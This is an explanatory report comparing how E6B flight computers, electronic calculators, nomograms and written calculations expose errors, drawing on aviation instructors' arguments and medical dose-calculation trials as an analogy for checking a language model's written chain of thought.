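# Do visible calculation steps make errors easier to catch? From the E6B flight computer to AI reasoning

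## What is being compared?

The E6B is a hand-held mechanical flight computer with a circular slide rule on one side and a grid for wind problems on the other. Student pilots still learn to use it. One reason instructors give is that a pilot who works a wind problem on an E6B can see when the answer is wrong, but may miss the error when typing the same problem into a calculator.

People now make much the same claim about artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people hope that someone who reads the reasoning will catch mistakes they couldn't see from the answer alone.

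According to *Understanding the E6B Flight Computer*, by the flying school Epic Flight Academy, the devices help to catch many errors because of their "graphic nature". Aviation writer Barry Schiff says in *Whiz wheels*, a column for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that after setting the wind, airspeed and course, the pilot can "visually verify that the solution is reasonably correct". Hackaday's *The Zero Power Flight Computer* (2026) discusses intuition, such as a feel for how much wind it takes to push an aircraft ten degrees off its track. All three sources offer experience and opinion, and none reports a measurement.

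Not every teacher thinks that calculating flights by hand makes flying safer. In *Navigation*, a 2019 lecture from MIT's ground school for private pilots, Greenspun told students about two people he had met. One was a student who worked every cross-country flight by hand on an E6B, and the other was a commercial pilot who planned to land with his son at a 2,500-foot strip, although an airport with a far longer runway was closer to their destination. No flight computer would have flagged that plan. The lecture's slides, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Private Pilot Ground School* (2020), call this sort of navigation a "fun skill" whose "relationship to safety is unclear".

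### Dalton's computer and what replaced it

Philip Dalton, a physicist, designed aids for aiming artillery before he qualified as a US naval aviator in 1931. He flew floatplanes over open sea from a cruiser, which moved while he was away. To find it again he relied on dead reckoning, which means working out a position from heading, speed, time and wind since the last known point. *Philip Dalton*, a short biography by Smith that draws on family letters, describes how Dalton's squadron commander had him rig a plotting board in the front seat and learn to write with one hand while he flew with the other. In 1933 the Navy made a board of his design standard in its aircraft. Dalton then worked on smaller versions, and in early 1936 he had two Army contracts.

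The wind grid was the new part. Dalton filed for a patent in 1936 and received it in 1937. It covers only the wind grid side, according to Sanik (1997) in *U.S. Army Air Corps Aerial Dead Reckoning Computer Type E-6B*; the front is a classical circular slide rule with markings for pilots. According to Hackaday, the Army Air Corps asked for a few changes to an earlier model and adopted the result as the E6B in 1938. Gleim Aviation (2019), a training company, gives the year as 1940. Dalton died in a training crash in July 1941. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Army ordered 400,000 E6Bs, according to Gleim.

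Catching errors plays little part in this history. According to Sanik, Dalton stressed in the patent that a pilot needs a device that works with one hand, because the other hand is flying the aircraft. Instructors seem to have started valuing the E6B's picture for exposing mistakes later, once there were faster ways to get the answer.

Pilots now mostly use those faster methods in daily flying. A GPS receiver displays groundspeed and track directly. Twombly (2020) writes in *Spin the Wheel* that tablet apps such as ForeFlight and Garmin Pilot have largely replaced both the mechanical E6B and its electronic versions. Schiff writes that the E6B remains more popular than electronic versions, which can also be true if he means dedicated calculators, not tablets. Greenspun called the E6B "a historical artifact" and advised students to let software fill in the navigation log.

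The mechanical E6B survives in training partly through habit and partly because of examinations. No US regulation requires pilots to master it, as Tom Horne noted in AOPA's *Working the wind wheel*, but many schools teach it. Horne argued for learning it because batteries and alternators fail. Godlewski (2026), in *How to Conquer the FAA Private Pilot Knowledge Test*, still tells candidates to learn it because some test centres do not allow an electronic version.

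### One problem, worked three ways

This report uses a wind problem from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pilot's handbook as an example for all the methods. An aircraft must travel due east, on a course of 090°. It flies at 120 knots (nautical miles per hour) through the air, and a 40-knot wind blows from the northeast, 045°. The pilot needs to know where to point the nose and how fast the aircraft will cover the ground. The answer is a heading of 076°, 14° to the left of the course, and a groundspeed of 88 knots.

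A pilot enters four numbers into an electronic flight computer and gets two back, but cannot see the steps in between. An answer given without the steps that led to it is an opaque output.

With pen, paper and a table of sines, the pilot can write the calculation out. The crosswind is 40 × sin 45°, or 28.3 knots. To cancel it, the aircraft must turn into the wind by the angle whose sine is 28.3 ÷ 120, which is 13.6°. The headwind is 40 × cos 45°, also 28.3 knots, so the groundspeed is 120 × cos 13.6° − 28.3, or about 88 knots. This method is step-visible because anyone can read the intermediate results and recalculate them.

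The handbook itself teaches a drawing method. The pilot draws a line due east for the course and, from the same starting point, an arrow 40 units long in the direction the wind is blowing. The pilot then draws a 120-unit line from the arrow's tip so that its far end meets the course line. The distance along the course from the starting point to that meeting point is the groundspeed, and the direction of the 120-unit line is the heading. The wind side of the E6B produces the same triangle with one pencil mark and a sliding grid. In a graphical method like this one, quantities appear as positions, lengths or angles, and a larger value looks larger.

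Slide rules do the same for multiplication and division, by setting lengths against each other. So do nomograms, which are printed charts of scales. A straight line through the known values on a nomogram gives the unknown one. To find the fuel used in 2.5 hours at 8 gallons an hour, a pilot lays a ruler across those two values and reads 20 gallons where it crosses a third scale.

Now suppose the pilot draws the wind arrow backwards, towards 045° instead of downwind from the starting point, a mistake the handbook warns against. This changes every later result that depends on the arrow, shown here for a flight of 220 nautical miles burning 8 gallons an hour.

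| | Wind the right way round | Wind reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 076° | 104° |
| Groundspeed | 88 knots | 145 knots |
| Flight time | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 31 min |
| Fuel | 20 gallons | 12 gallons |

This is a gross error, meaning one large enough to matter in practice, but every figure in the right-hand column would be ordinary on another day. On the electronic device, the pilot sees 104 and 145 and has no particular reason to question them. The written version has a plus sign where a minus sign should be, which a careful reader may or may not notice. In the drawing, the line for speed over the ground is longer than the line for speed through the air, although the aircraft is supposed to be flying into a headwind.

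A pilot with a calculator could catch this error too. A wind from the northeast slows an aircraft flying east, so 145 knots cannot be right. Comparing a result with the size or direction one expects is a plausibility check, and it doesn't require a picture. In the lecture, Greenspun made such a check for a course due south with the wind from the right. Before touching the E6B, he said he hoped the answer would be to steer a little to the right, and it was 4° to the right. So the claim about the E6B must be that the picture prompts such checks or makes them easier. Working with the picture for long enough may also teach pilots what to expect, in which case they could keep that benefit when they switch to a calculator.

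The example also distinguishes two easily confused properties, readable steps and quantities shown spatially. The written calculation has readable steps, but 88 and 145 take up about the same room on the page. A GPS moving map shows the aircraft's position as a place, but not how the receiver calculated it. The wind triangle has readable steps and also shows quantities as lengths. If people make fewer mistakes with it, we can't tell from that result alone whether the steps or the lengths are responsible.

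### Preventing an error, noticing it, finding it

"Catching errors" covers at least three outcomes, and a method can be good at one of them and poor at another.

The electronic device has a real advantage in preventing errors, as distinct from catching them. Hillsboro Aero Academy's *What is an E6B Flight Computer?* lists among the device's benefits that clear numerical outputs eliminate mistakes in reading a scale. Such mistakes do occur, though they are usually small. In *A Tale of Two Whiz Wheels*, Vorkoetter (2006) solved one wind problem on an E6B and on a rival mechanical computer and got groundspeeds of 93 and 94 knots, where the exact figure was 93.397. He judged a discrepancy of about 1% insignificant, given how loosely pilots hold a heading and how loosely the weather follows the forecast. That seems fair, and it suggests that the two sides are partly arguing about different errors.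 The calculator prevents small ones, while defenders of the E6B worry about the large ones that remain and claim only that the pilot will notice them, not that the pilot will avoid making them.

Noticing an error means knowing that something is wrong, without necessarily knowing what. A pilot may notice that a calculated groundspeed of 145 knots is too high for a flight into a headwind, but the cause could be a reversed wind, a mistyped airspeed or a misread course. For a calculation that takes half a minute, noticing is often enough, because the pilot can start again.

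Locating the error means finding where the work went wrong, in this case the arrow that points the wrong way. This matters more as the work gets longer. If the last number in forty pages of engineering calculations looks odd, someone who can't find the error may have to redo them all, and may well make the same mistake again.

Experiments often mix these outcomes. Many count wrong final answers, but that count can be low either because people made few errors or because they made many and corrected them. In other experiments, people judge whether a finished solution is right. The usual score is verification accuracy, the share of solutions that the checker correctly judges to be right or wrong. It has to cover correct solutions as well as wrong ones, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but is no help. A few experiments also test error localisation, which means identifying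 the exact step where the solution fails. A result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

### Language models and written reasoning

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts the next token over and over across an enormous number of passages. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody writes in the rules of arithmetic or navigation, so the model acquires whatever methods it has for such problems through this training.

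When someone asks the trained model a question, the same computation runs repeatedly. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so each output token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

This loop is why writing before answering can help a model. In the fuel problem, a plane flies 220 nautical miles at 88 knots and burns 8 gallons an hour. If the model has to answer at once, it must get from the question to "20" in a single pass, which consists of a fixed number of operations in sequence. If it first writes that 220 ÷ 88 is 2.5 hours, later passes can use that figure and only have to multiply it by 8. The written text gives the model extra rounds of computation and a place to keep partial results. The intermediate reasoning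 a language model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

In the early 2020s, researchers found that models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included worked examples or a request to think step by step. Developers have since trained models to write chains of thought without being asked, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. On hard problems, these chains can be many thousands of tokens long, and some companies show users only a summary. As with Dalton's computer, the main aim was to get good answers, and the chance for a person to check the work was a side effect.

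A model's answer alone is opaque, like the two numbers on the electronic flight computer. A chain of thought is step-visible but not graphical, because "2.5 hours" and "25 hours" differ on the page by only a dot. It is therefore closest to the pen-and-paper solution of the wind problem, and any benefit pilots get from seeing lengths and angles may not carry over. A pilot using the E6B is also checking a calculation they did themselves, whereas the reader of a chain of thought is checking steps that a machine wrote.

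For AI, the comparison is between people who read a model's chain of thought and people who see only its answer. The question is whether those who read the chain of thought reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting more of the right ones, and whether they can find the step that failed. The result depends on how carefully people read and on whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

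## How does an E6B show that an answer is wrong?

The two sides of an E6B expose errors in different ways. The slide rule on the front doesn't show where the decimal point goes, so the pilot needs a rough answer in mind before reading the exact one. On the wind side, the pilot makes a scale drawing of the problem.

### A scale with no decimal point

On the front of the E6B, a disc turns inside a fixed outer ring, and both carry the same logarithmic scale. A number x sits at an angle of 360° × log₁₀(x) from the starting mark, which puts 2 at 108.37°, 3 at 171.76° and 6 at 280.13°. To multiply 2 by 3, the pilot turns the disc until its starting mark is opposite 2 on the ring, then finds 3 on the disc and reads the number opposite it on the ring. The 3 is now 108.37° + 171.76° = 280.13° around the ring, so it is opposite 6. Adding the angles multiplies the numbers because the angles are proportional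 to the numbers' logarithms.

Multiplying 4 by 5 takes 468.37°, which is more than a full turn, and ends opposite the 2. The answer is 20, but 2, 20 and 200 share one position because multiplying by ten adds exactly one full turn, and the scale doesn't show how many turns were made.

The E6B's wheel doesn't show how many zeros an answer has, so the pilot has to supply them. In AOPA's *Since You Asked*, flight instructor Rod Machado gives the example of an aircraft that covers 60 miles in 30 minutes. The pointer stops at 12, and the pilot needs a rough estimate beforehand to know that the speed is 120 mph, not 12 or 1,200. Machado thinks the habit of estimating first makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer without thinking.

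On the slide-rule side of the E6B, a larger value does not always look larger. A misplaced decimal point is a clear example of a gross error, but the slide rule cannot show it, so any protection comes from the pilot's own estimate. The slide rule also creates more chances for this error, because the user has to place the decimal point at every reading, whereas a calculator given the right inputs always places it correctly.

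### The wind triangle on a sliding card

The sides of the wind triangle are the aircraft's motion through the air, the wind, and the resulting motion over the ground. The back of the E6B has a transparent disc with a compass ring around it and a small circle at its centre. A card slides behind the disc. Straight lines fan out from a single point on the card, and arcs cross them to mark speeds in knots. The ground side of the triangle runs straight up the card from that point to the centre of the disc. The pilot makes a pencil mark for the wind. The line from the point where the fan starts to the mark is the aircraft's motion through the air, and the short gap between the mark and the centre is the wind.

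Take a flight of 120 nautical miles due east, on a course of 090°, at a true airspeed of 100 knots. The wind blows from the north, 360°, at 20 knots, and the engine burns 8 gallons an hour. The pilot works through it like this:

1. Turn the compass ring until 360° is at the top, and make a pencil mark 20 knots above the centre.
2. Turn the ring until the course, 090°, is at the top. The mark swings round to the left.
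3. Slide the card until the mark lies on the 100-knot arc. The mark is now on the line for 11.5° left, so the heading is 078.5°, or about 078°. The centre of the disc lies over 98 knots, which is the groundspeed.
4. Turn the E6B over and set the 60 on the disc, which stands for 60 minutes, opposite 98 on the ring. Opposite 12 on the ring, read here as 120 miles, the disc shows 73.5 minutes.
5. Set the 60 opposite 8 on the ring, for 8 gallons an hour. Opposite 73.5 on the disc, the ring shows the digits 98.

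The slide-rule steps work because each setting of the disc fixes one ratio all the way round, such as 98 to 60, which equals 120 to 73.5. In the last step, the pilot reads "98" and has to decide where the decimal point goes. A little over an hour at 8 gallons an hour is about 10 gallons, so the answer is 9.8 gallons.

### Three planted errors

Suppose the pilot makes one of three mistakes. The pilot could enter the wind as coming from 180° instead of 360°, type a fuel flow of 80 gallons an hour into a calculator instead of 8, or enter the wind as 350° instead of 360°.

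| | Heading | Groundspeed | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 078.5° | 98 knots | 73.5 min | 9.8 gallons |
| Wind from 180° | 101.5° | 98 knots | 73.5 min | 9.8 gallons |
| Fuel flow of 80 | 078.5° | 98 knots | 73.5 min | 98 gallons |
| Wind from 350° | 078.6° | 101.5 knots | 70.9 min | 9.5 gallons |

Reversing the wind does not change the groundspeed, time or fuel, so checking whether those three are plausible will not reveal the error. Only the heading is wrong. It points the aircraft south of its course, and the wind pushes it further south. After 73.5 minutes the aircraft is 49 nautical miles south of the destination, about twice as far off as if the pilot had ignored the wind.

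On the E6B, the pencil mark ends up to the right of centre. With 090° at the top of the ring, north is on the left, so a pilot who remembers that the wind is northerly can see that the mark is on the wrong side. In *A Tale of Two Whiz Wheels*, Vorkoetter uses the side the mark is on to decide whether to add or subtract the correction. Someone with an electronic device could also catch the error, but would need an extra step of reasoning, to notice that 101.5° is to the right of the course and work out that this only makes sense with wind from the right.

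But the drawing only helps if the pilot knows the true wind and entered it wrongly. If the pilot misread the forecast and believes the wind is southerly, the drawing accurately shows the wrong wind and looks fine.

The mistyped fuel flow gives an answer of 98 gallons, which anyone who knows the size of the tanks should reject on any device. Some Cessna 172s, a common training aircraft, hold 42 gallons. The wheel prevents this typing error because 8 and 80 are in the same place, but the pilot can still read 9.8 as 98 at the end.

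Entering the wind as 350° shifts the pencil mark by about 3.5 knots on the card's scale, and the drawing looks normal. The mistake is nearly harmless, since the pilot's estimated arrival time is only two and a half minutes too early and the fuel estimate is a third of a gallon too low.

Larger errors can stay invisible too, because the drawing is much better at exposing a wrong side or direction than a wrong amount. Suppose the pilot enters the right wind direction but a speed of 30 knots instead of 20. The mark is on the correct side, a little further out, and the heading comes to 072.5°. At the planned arrival time, the aircraft is nearly 13 nautical miles north of the destination, easily far enough to miss a small airfield.

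### What instructors claim, and the replies

Schiff and Hirschman took opposite sides on the E6B in *Dogfight*, for AOPA. Schiff's column describes a visual check, and he also argued that electronic computers are more prone to input errors and that pilots too often presume the results are correct.

Flight instructors made similar arguments in 2019 in *Point/Counterpoint*, in AOPA's CFI-to-CFI Newsletter. John Majane thought that the E6B reduces "giga errors" because wrong answers are easy to recognise. Steve Hurst had taught students who had never seen a slide rule, and he found that calculator users often had no idea of the answer's approximate size or direction. He added that students can safely use a calculator once they have learned to visualise and estimate.

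Majane's claim is about using the device, while Hurst's is about what students learn from it, and they might be able to learn to estimate some other way. Jim Walp, another contributor to the CFI-to-CFI Newsletter, wanted all pilots to estimate the answer closely before "pushing the magic button or spinning the whiz wheel". A pilot who did this would catch most gross errors on either device. Walp still preferred the wheel for students, because entering values on it makes them think about orders of magnitude.

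The most damaging reply came from Rebecca Gibson, an instructor who admires the E6B. In *It's the Teacher, Not the Tool*, published in the next issue of the CFI-to-CFI Newsletter, she wrote that it is possible to teach "button pushing" on an E6B. A student who follows the steps without understanding them, as Gibson once did, can be as lost as one who follows a line on a GPS screen. The wheel also takes more mental effort, which can tire and distract a beginner.

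Vorkoetter's experience supports this. He describes himself as mathematically inclined, yet the E6B seemed "a bit magical" to him until he realised that he had been drawing the wind triangle to scale and measuring it. The pilot draws only one mark or arrow on an E6B and has to recognise the other two sides of the triangle among the printed lines.

Hirschman replied to Schiff that people make mistakes on mechanical computers too, especially when working one with a thumb in a bumpy cockpit. He pointed out that modern avionics constantly calculate distance, fuel and time, often displaying them graphically, and that GPS updates groundspeed five times a second. But he admitted that pilots enter wrong waypoints and fuel quantities.

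The GPS point seems stronger than the one about thumbs. With an E6B, a pilot can only compare the plan with their own expectations, whereas GPS measures what the aircraft is doing. It would show the reversed wind in the example within minutes, as a track bending south, even if the pilot had misread the forecast. However, that check comes after take-off, and a pilot who has planned for too little fuel would be better off finding out before then.

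### Errors that the wheel adds

*Reimagining the Traditional Flight Computer* (Alnasir, 2025) gives the most systematic list of what goes wrong on mechanical flight computers. Alnasir, a private pilot and software engineer, makes a competing app and so has an interest in finding fault with these devices. Alnasir derived the list by analyzing how the devices work and did not count how often pilots make each mistake, but the mistakes are easy to reproduce.

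The pilot has to judge positions between the printed marks by eye. On the E6B's logarithmic scale, a given angle represents the same percentage change everywhere, and 1% is about 1.6°, or 1.4 millimetres on a scale with a radius of 5 centimetres. Small misreadings also add up, because each result feeds into the next. In the example flight, if the pilot reads the groundspeed 1% too low and then the time and fuel each 1% too high, the fuel comes to 10.1 gallons instead of 9.8, a difference too small to worry about on a short flight.

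Errors on the wind side can be much larger. Alnasir lists a misplaced wind mark, the wrong speed arc, a misread angle, and confusion between the low-speed and high-speed scales. He thinks time pressure and turbulence make these errors more likely. One way to use the wrong arc is to slide the card until the *centre* of the disc is at the airspeed, and then read the groundspeed under the pencil mark. In the example flight, that gives 102 knots instead of 98, a difference nobody would notice. In the FAA problem from the previous section, with a 40-knot wind from ahead and to the left, the same mistake gives 151 knots instead of 88. A calculator with a labelled airspeed input prevents this mistake.

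Alnasir also argues that the wheel gives learners little help in diagnosing a wrong result, because it does not display the intermediate assumptions. This is true of the slide-rule side but not the wind side. On the wind side, the pencil mark stays where it was, so the pilot can turn the ring back and check that it stands for 20 knots from 360°. On the slide-rule side, setting the fuel flow erases the groundspeed setting, so someone who gets an odd fuel figure can find the cause only if they wrote down the groundspeed and time along the way. In a long calculation, then, the pilot's written log makes the steps visible, and a calculator user can keep the same log.

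Alnasir grants that mechanical computers are transparent in another sense, because they store no data and contain no hidden logic. This has made them good for teaching.

For a landing on runway 23 with a 12-knot wind from 285°, a typical electronic flight computer displays the headwind and crosswind as two numbers. The competing app calculates the same numbers and also draws the wind as an arrow against the runway. This should work as well as an E6B if pilots catch errors because they see the wind, but not if they catch them because they have worked the problem by hand. The instructors' arguments don't distinguish between these explanations, and Alnasir accepts that an app may make users complacent if they lose their understanding of the calculation.

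### Why schools still teach it

Pilots mostly don't keep using the E6B on real flights, where mistakes are dangerous, so exposing mistakes is presumably not the main reason they value it. Even Schiff says pilots use handheld flight computers mostly for training and written exams, and he suggests that part of the E6B's appeal is as a status symbol. Hirschman gradually stopped carrying his and didn't miss it. Vorkoetter, answering a reader's comment, said he had used a flight computer in the air only during training, and that mental arithmetic was faster and just as accurate.

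By Vorkoetter's own account, the E6B illustrates more of the wind triangle than its rival, the Jeppesen CR, but he came to prefer the CR, partly because the small model fits in a jacket pocket. The CR shows more of the steps as numbers. For a course of 240° and a 30-knot wind from 290°, its user reads off a crosswind of 23 knots and a headwind of 19 knots on the way to the answer, figures that an E6B user never sees.

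Exam rules explain some of the E6B's survival, but less than one might think, because they also allow electronic calculators. The FAA's *AC 60-11C* stated that the tests were about concepts, not rote calculation, and allowed all models of aviation calculator directly related to the test. The FAA cancelled that circular in August 2025 and moved the information into an internal order. MTSU's copy of the test procedures, *Knowledge Test Procedures and Tips*, also lists both electronic and mechanical calculators as acceptable. FAA rules already covered electronic calculators in 1979, in *Aids Authorized for Use by Airman Written Test Applicants*.

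Most candidates would use their phones if they could, but Gleim Aviation warned in 2020 that test centres do not permit E6B apps on phones, and that staff may refuse a personal calculator if the candidate cannot prove that its memory can be erased. A mechanical E6B has no memory to erase. It also costs much less than a dedicated electronic model, which matters to a student who may never use either one again. But a mechanical E6B is not an advantage on every exam question. David MacRae complained in the CFI-to-CFI Newsletter that some questions now require a long series of calculations, with answer choices so close together that candidates must repeat the whole series to be sure.

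Nearly everyone who defends the E6B points out that it needs no batteries, which is a reason to carry one as a backup but has nothing to do with catching errors. Other reasons are closer to tradition. Godlewski, in *Make Friends With the E6B*, calls the mechanical version the "cursive writing" of aviation, and teaches both the mechanical and electronic versions because pilots still use both. The West Point Flying Team held a class on the E6B to prepare for an intercollegiate competition, according to the FAASTeam's *Using the E6B*. But a writer for PRA, a rotorcraft association, wondered why some instructors have such a fixation with a primitive tool of limited accuracy.

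Many defenders agree that the E6B is valuable for teaching the wind triangle. Schiff thinks nothing electronic can match it for learning how wind affects a flight. Machado recommends it for basic training and is happy for students to move on to an electronic version afterwards. MacRae similarly thinks that without the concepts, the calculator becomes a "black box". Being able to see the working probably helps keep the E6B in schools, but more because it helps explain wind than because it helps catch mistakes. Price and exam rules might have kept it there anyway.

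### The Iowa State experiment

Researchers at Iowa State University ran an experiment that bears on Hurst's claim about learning. Volz, Yang and colleagues first described it in *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (2016), and Volz reported the scores for each session in *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018).

Volz first interviewed six experienced pilots, who described much the same practice as the instructors had. They preferred automation for exact figures but checked the answers against their own estimates. They thought it vital to learn to do the calculations by hand first, and said that noticing when a number looks wrong comes with experience.

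The experiment used students with no background in flight planning. Of the 59 who started, 46 finished. Each learned to use a mechanical E6B and had to get every question right on a practice test before the first session. They then attended five sessions, two weeks apart, and answered six questions at each on headings, groundspeeds, distances, times and fuel. One group used the mechanical E6B every time. Another alternated between it and an electronic E6B on a tablet. A third used the mechanical E6B in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three between. No one told the students how well they had done.

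| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel throughout | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
| Tablet in the middle | 78% | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 37% |

Between the first and last sessions, scores fell by about 40 percentage points in the group that had switched to tablets and by about 20 in the group that had used the wheel throughout. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The three groups' scores in the last session did not differ significantly. Students returning from the tablet also found the wheel harder work and took about 10 minutes on average, compared with under 7 for those who had kept practising.

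Volz concludes that using the automated aid did not maintain the students' skills, and that calculation and estimation had both degraded. The conclusion about calculating with the E6B wheel is reasonable, but the one about estimation goes beyond the data. The experiment recorded correct answers, effort and time, and did not measure estimation separately. Everyone took the final test on the wheel, which favoured students who had practised on it. A student could do badly on that test because they had forgotten how to use the wheel, and still know that a headwind slows an aircraft down.

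The results also cast some doubt on the E6B defenders' claim that wrong answers are easy to recognise. Two weeks after a perfect practice test, students in the wheel group handed in tests with nearly half the answers wrong. They either did not recognise the errors or did not manage to fix them. Students using the tablet got at least 90% right.

This is limited evidence, partly because the students had never planned a flight and so had little sense of what a reasonable answer would be. The interviewed pilots said that sense comes with experience. The marking was also strict, allowing an error of only one unit in the last significant digit. One sample question asks how long it takes to fly 524 nautical miles at 125 knots. The answer is about 251 minutes, so if the marker allowed one minute either way, the tolerance was 0.4%, or about half a millimetre on a scale with a 5-centimetre radius.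 Some of the "wrong" answers may have been good enough for a pilot, but the scores do not distinguish a slightly misread scale from a reversed wind.

Students using the tablet also had help. The instructions told them which menus to use for each question, to prevent errors with the device. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often people mistype a number or choose the wrong function without that help. It also didn't test which students would notice a wrong answer planted on the tablet, as researchers have done with ordinary calculators.

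## Do people make fewer serious errors with graphical methods?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial comparing gross errors on the mechanical E6B and an electronic flight computer. The Iowa State experiment (Volz, 2018) comes closest, because it randomly assigned the students to groups. In the second session, one group used the wheel and the other two used tablets, which makes that session a small trial of the two devices. The tablet groups did far better, but the marking was so strict that the scores are better evidence about precision than about serious mistakes.

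Other comparisons in aviation are less direct. *VFR Flight Planning with Paper Charts versus Electronic Charts* (Babb, 2016) compared skill and knowledge between people who planned with an E6B, paper chart and plotter and people who planned with the ForeFlight app. Because all three tools changed at once, the study cannot isolate the effect of the E6B. Alnasir argues that an app that draws the wind triangle helps pilots detect errors quickly, but he did not test this on users.

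In an older study, *Investigation and Evaluation of a Computer Program*, McAlindon (1989) had 30 flight students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University plan a 28-mile flight in Florida by the methods their courses taught, which probably meant an E6B. The students then planned the return flight with a Macintosh program. McAlindon checked 15 entries on each plan and found 112 errors in the hand-made plans and 55 in the computer plans. Of the 112 errors, 32 were in the outside temperature or the aircraft's identification and equipment code, which have little to do with navigation. Heading, groundspeed and time together had 19 errors by hand and 6 by computer. All the students used the computer second, after practising on the same route.

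The program also gave the wrong fuel burn in 29 of the 30 plans, which accounts for more than half of the computer errors. It gave the wrong magnetic variation, the local difference between true and magnetic north, in all 30. McAlindon blamed faulty programming for both and left variation out of the count. Including it would have made the totals 112 and 85. In a sample printout, the fuel for the return flight is 1.9 gallons, compared with 3.4 in the plan that instructors had checked. The students had just planned the same 28 miles by hand, so they could have compared the two figures, but McAlindon does not report whether any of them noticed the error.

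### Nomograms against calculators

Medicine offers more direct tests. *Using Nomograms to Reduce Harm from Clinical Calculations* (Thimbleby and Williams, 2013) describes hospital staff leaving out a decimal point when typing a drug dose and not noticing, a problem an E6B instructor would recognise. Thimbleby and Williams consider general-purpose calculators unnecessarily hazardous in clinics and think regulators should hold them to standards similar to those for medical apps. They think combining simple graphical aids with touch screens is promising, but want hospitals to test any such system as they would test a treatment.

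A nomogram for multiplication can have three upright logarithmic scales. Suppose each tenfold increase takes up 100 millimetres on the outer two. A ruler laid across them meets the middle line at the average of the two heights, so on the middle scale, which shows the product, a tenfold increase takes up 50 millimetres. Misreading that scale by 1 millimetre causes an error of about 5%. A 25% error requires a misreading of nearly 5 millimetres, and a tenfold error requires one of 50. Unlike the scale on the E6B's wheel, the middle scale doesn't repeat, so 840 and 8,400 are in different places. One would therefore expect a nomogram to produce many small errors and few very large ones.

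In *Comparison of three techniques using the Parkland Formula to aid fluid resuscitation*, Theron, Bodger and Williams (2014) tested this with fluid calculations for burns patients. The Parkland formula estimates how much fluid an adult needs in the first 24 hours after a serious burn, usually by multiplying 4 millilitres by the patient's weight in kilograms and by the percentage of the body burned. For a 70-kilogram patient with burns over 30% of the body, it gives 8,400 millilitres. In the randomised study, 28 participants performed 252 calculations for computer-generated patients, using a new nomogram, an electronic calculator, and pen and paper.

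| | Nomogram | Calculator | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by at least 25% | 6.0% | 17.9% | 25% |
| Wrong by at least 50% | 1.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Wrong by at least 75% | 0% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Mean time | 94 seconds | 73 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Mean difficulty, out of 100 | 23 | 17 | 70 |

The percentages fit 84 calculations with each method, or three per person, which would mean people made 5 errors of at least 25% with the nomogram, 15 with the calculator and 21 with pen and paper. Seven of the calculator errors were at least 75%, compared with none of the nomogram errors, as one would expect from the nomogram's scale. The numbers are small, though, and one person who misunderstood a method could have added three errors to its total.

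Fifteen participants preferred the calculator, 12 preferred the nomogram and one rated them equally. The calculator was faster and felt slightly easier, and people may not have known how often they got wrong answers with it.

A second trial used a different calculation, the largest safe dose of a local anaesthetic. The limit is in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the doctor injects millilitres of a solution whose label gives its strength as a percentage. For a 70-kilogram patient and a limit of 3 milligrams per kilogram, the maximum is 210 milligrams. A 1% solution contains 10 milligrams per millilitre, so the maximum volume is 21 millilitres. A doctor who forgets to divide by ten would get 210 millilitres.

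Williams and Walker designed a chart for calculating the maximum dose of local anaesthetic (*A nomogram for calculating the maximum dose of local anaesthetic*, 2014). Its results differed from a spreadsheet's by an average of 0.07 millilitres, and nearly all were within 0.4 millilitres, so the chart itself is precise enough. *The accuracy of timed maximum local anaesthetic dose calculations* (Walker, Williams and Williams, 2017) reports a later test of the chart, in which forty anaesthetists calculated doses of eight formulations for simulated patients, completing 120 calculations with each method.

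| | Nomogram | Calculator | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 of 120 | 71 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| At least 120% of the recommended dose | 5 of 120 | 14 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Median time | 23.0 seconds | 24.5 seconds | 38.0 seconds |

The nomogram again did best, although 35 of its 120 answers were wrong. The evidence that it produced more correct answers than the calculator is modest. Walker and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 4, meaning their data are four times as probable if the two methods differ as if they don't. The factor for the nomogram against pen and paper is 287.

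Both trials took place away from real patients, without interruptions or the risk that a mistake would cause serious harm. Two designers of the anaesthetic nomogram also helped to test it, which is a conflict of interest, and one of them, Williams, co-wrote the burns trial. Designers can explain their own chart well and may choose problems that suit it. The results are worth taking seriously, but a trial by people who had not designed a chart would add more than another by the same group.

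### Why didn't written steps help?

Pen and paper was the method with visible steps in these trials, and it did no better than the calculator, which suggests that readable steps were not what protected people. In the burns trial, pen and paper did worse than the calculator at every error level and took almost three times as long. The anaesthetists also got the fewest correct answers with pen and paper, though they made about as many large overdoses with it as with the calculator.

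Unlike written arithmetic, a nomogram shows quantities as positions, and its users don't have to do the arithmetic. So its success is not evidence that visible steps prevent errors.

The trials don't isolate the effect of visible steps either, because using pen and paper also adds work. Someone multiplying by hand can forget to carry a digit, which doesn't happen with a calculator. People may have caught many such slips by rereading their work, but the trials counted only the errors that remained. A fairer comparison would give everyone a calculator and have half of them write down each intermediate result.

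The difficulty of the arithmetic can matter more than the tool. *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin* compares two doses of a drug for prolonged seizures in children, 18 and 20 milligrams per kilogram. Without a calculator, people made errors of more than 10% in 9.3% of calculations at the lower dose but only 0.33% at the higher one. A calculator cut the error rate at the lower dose to 0.66% and made no significant difference at the higher one. Choosing a round number therefore prevented about as many errors as providing calculators, without visible steps or a graphical method.

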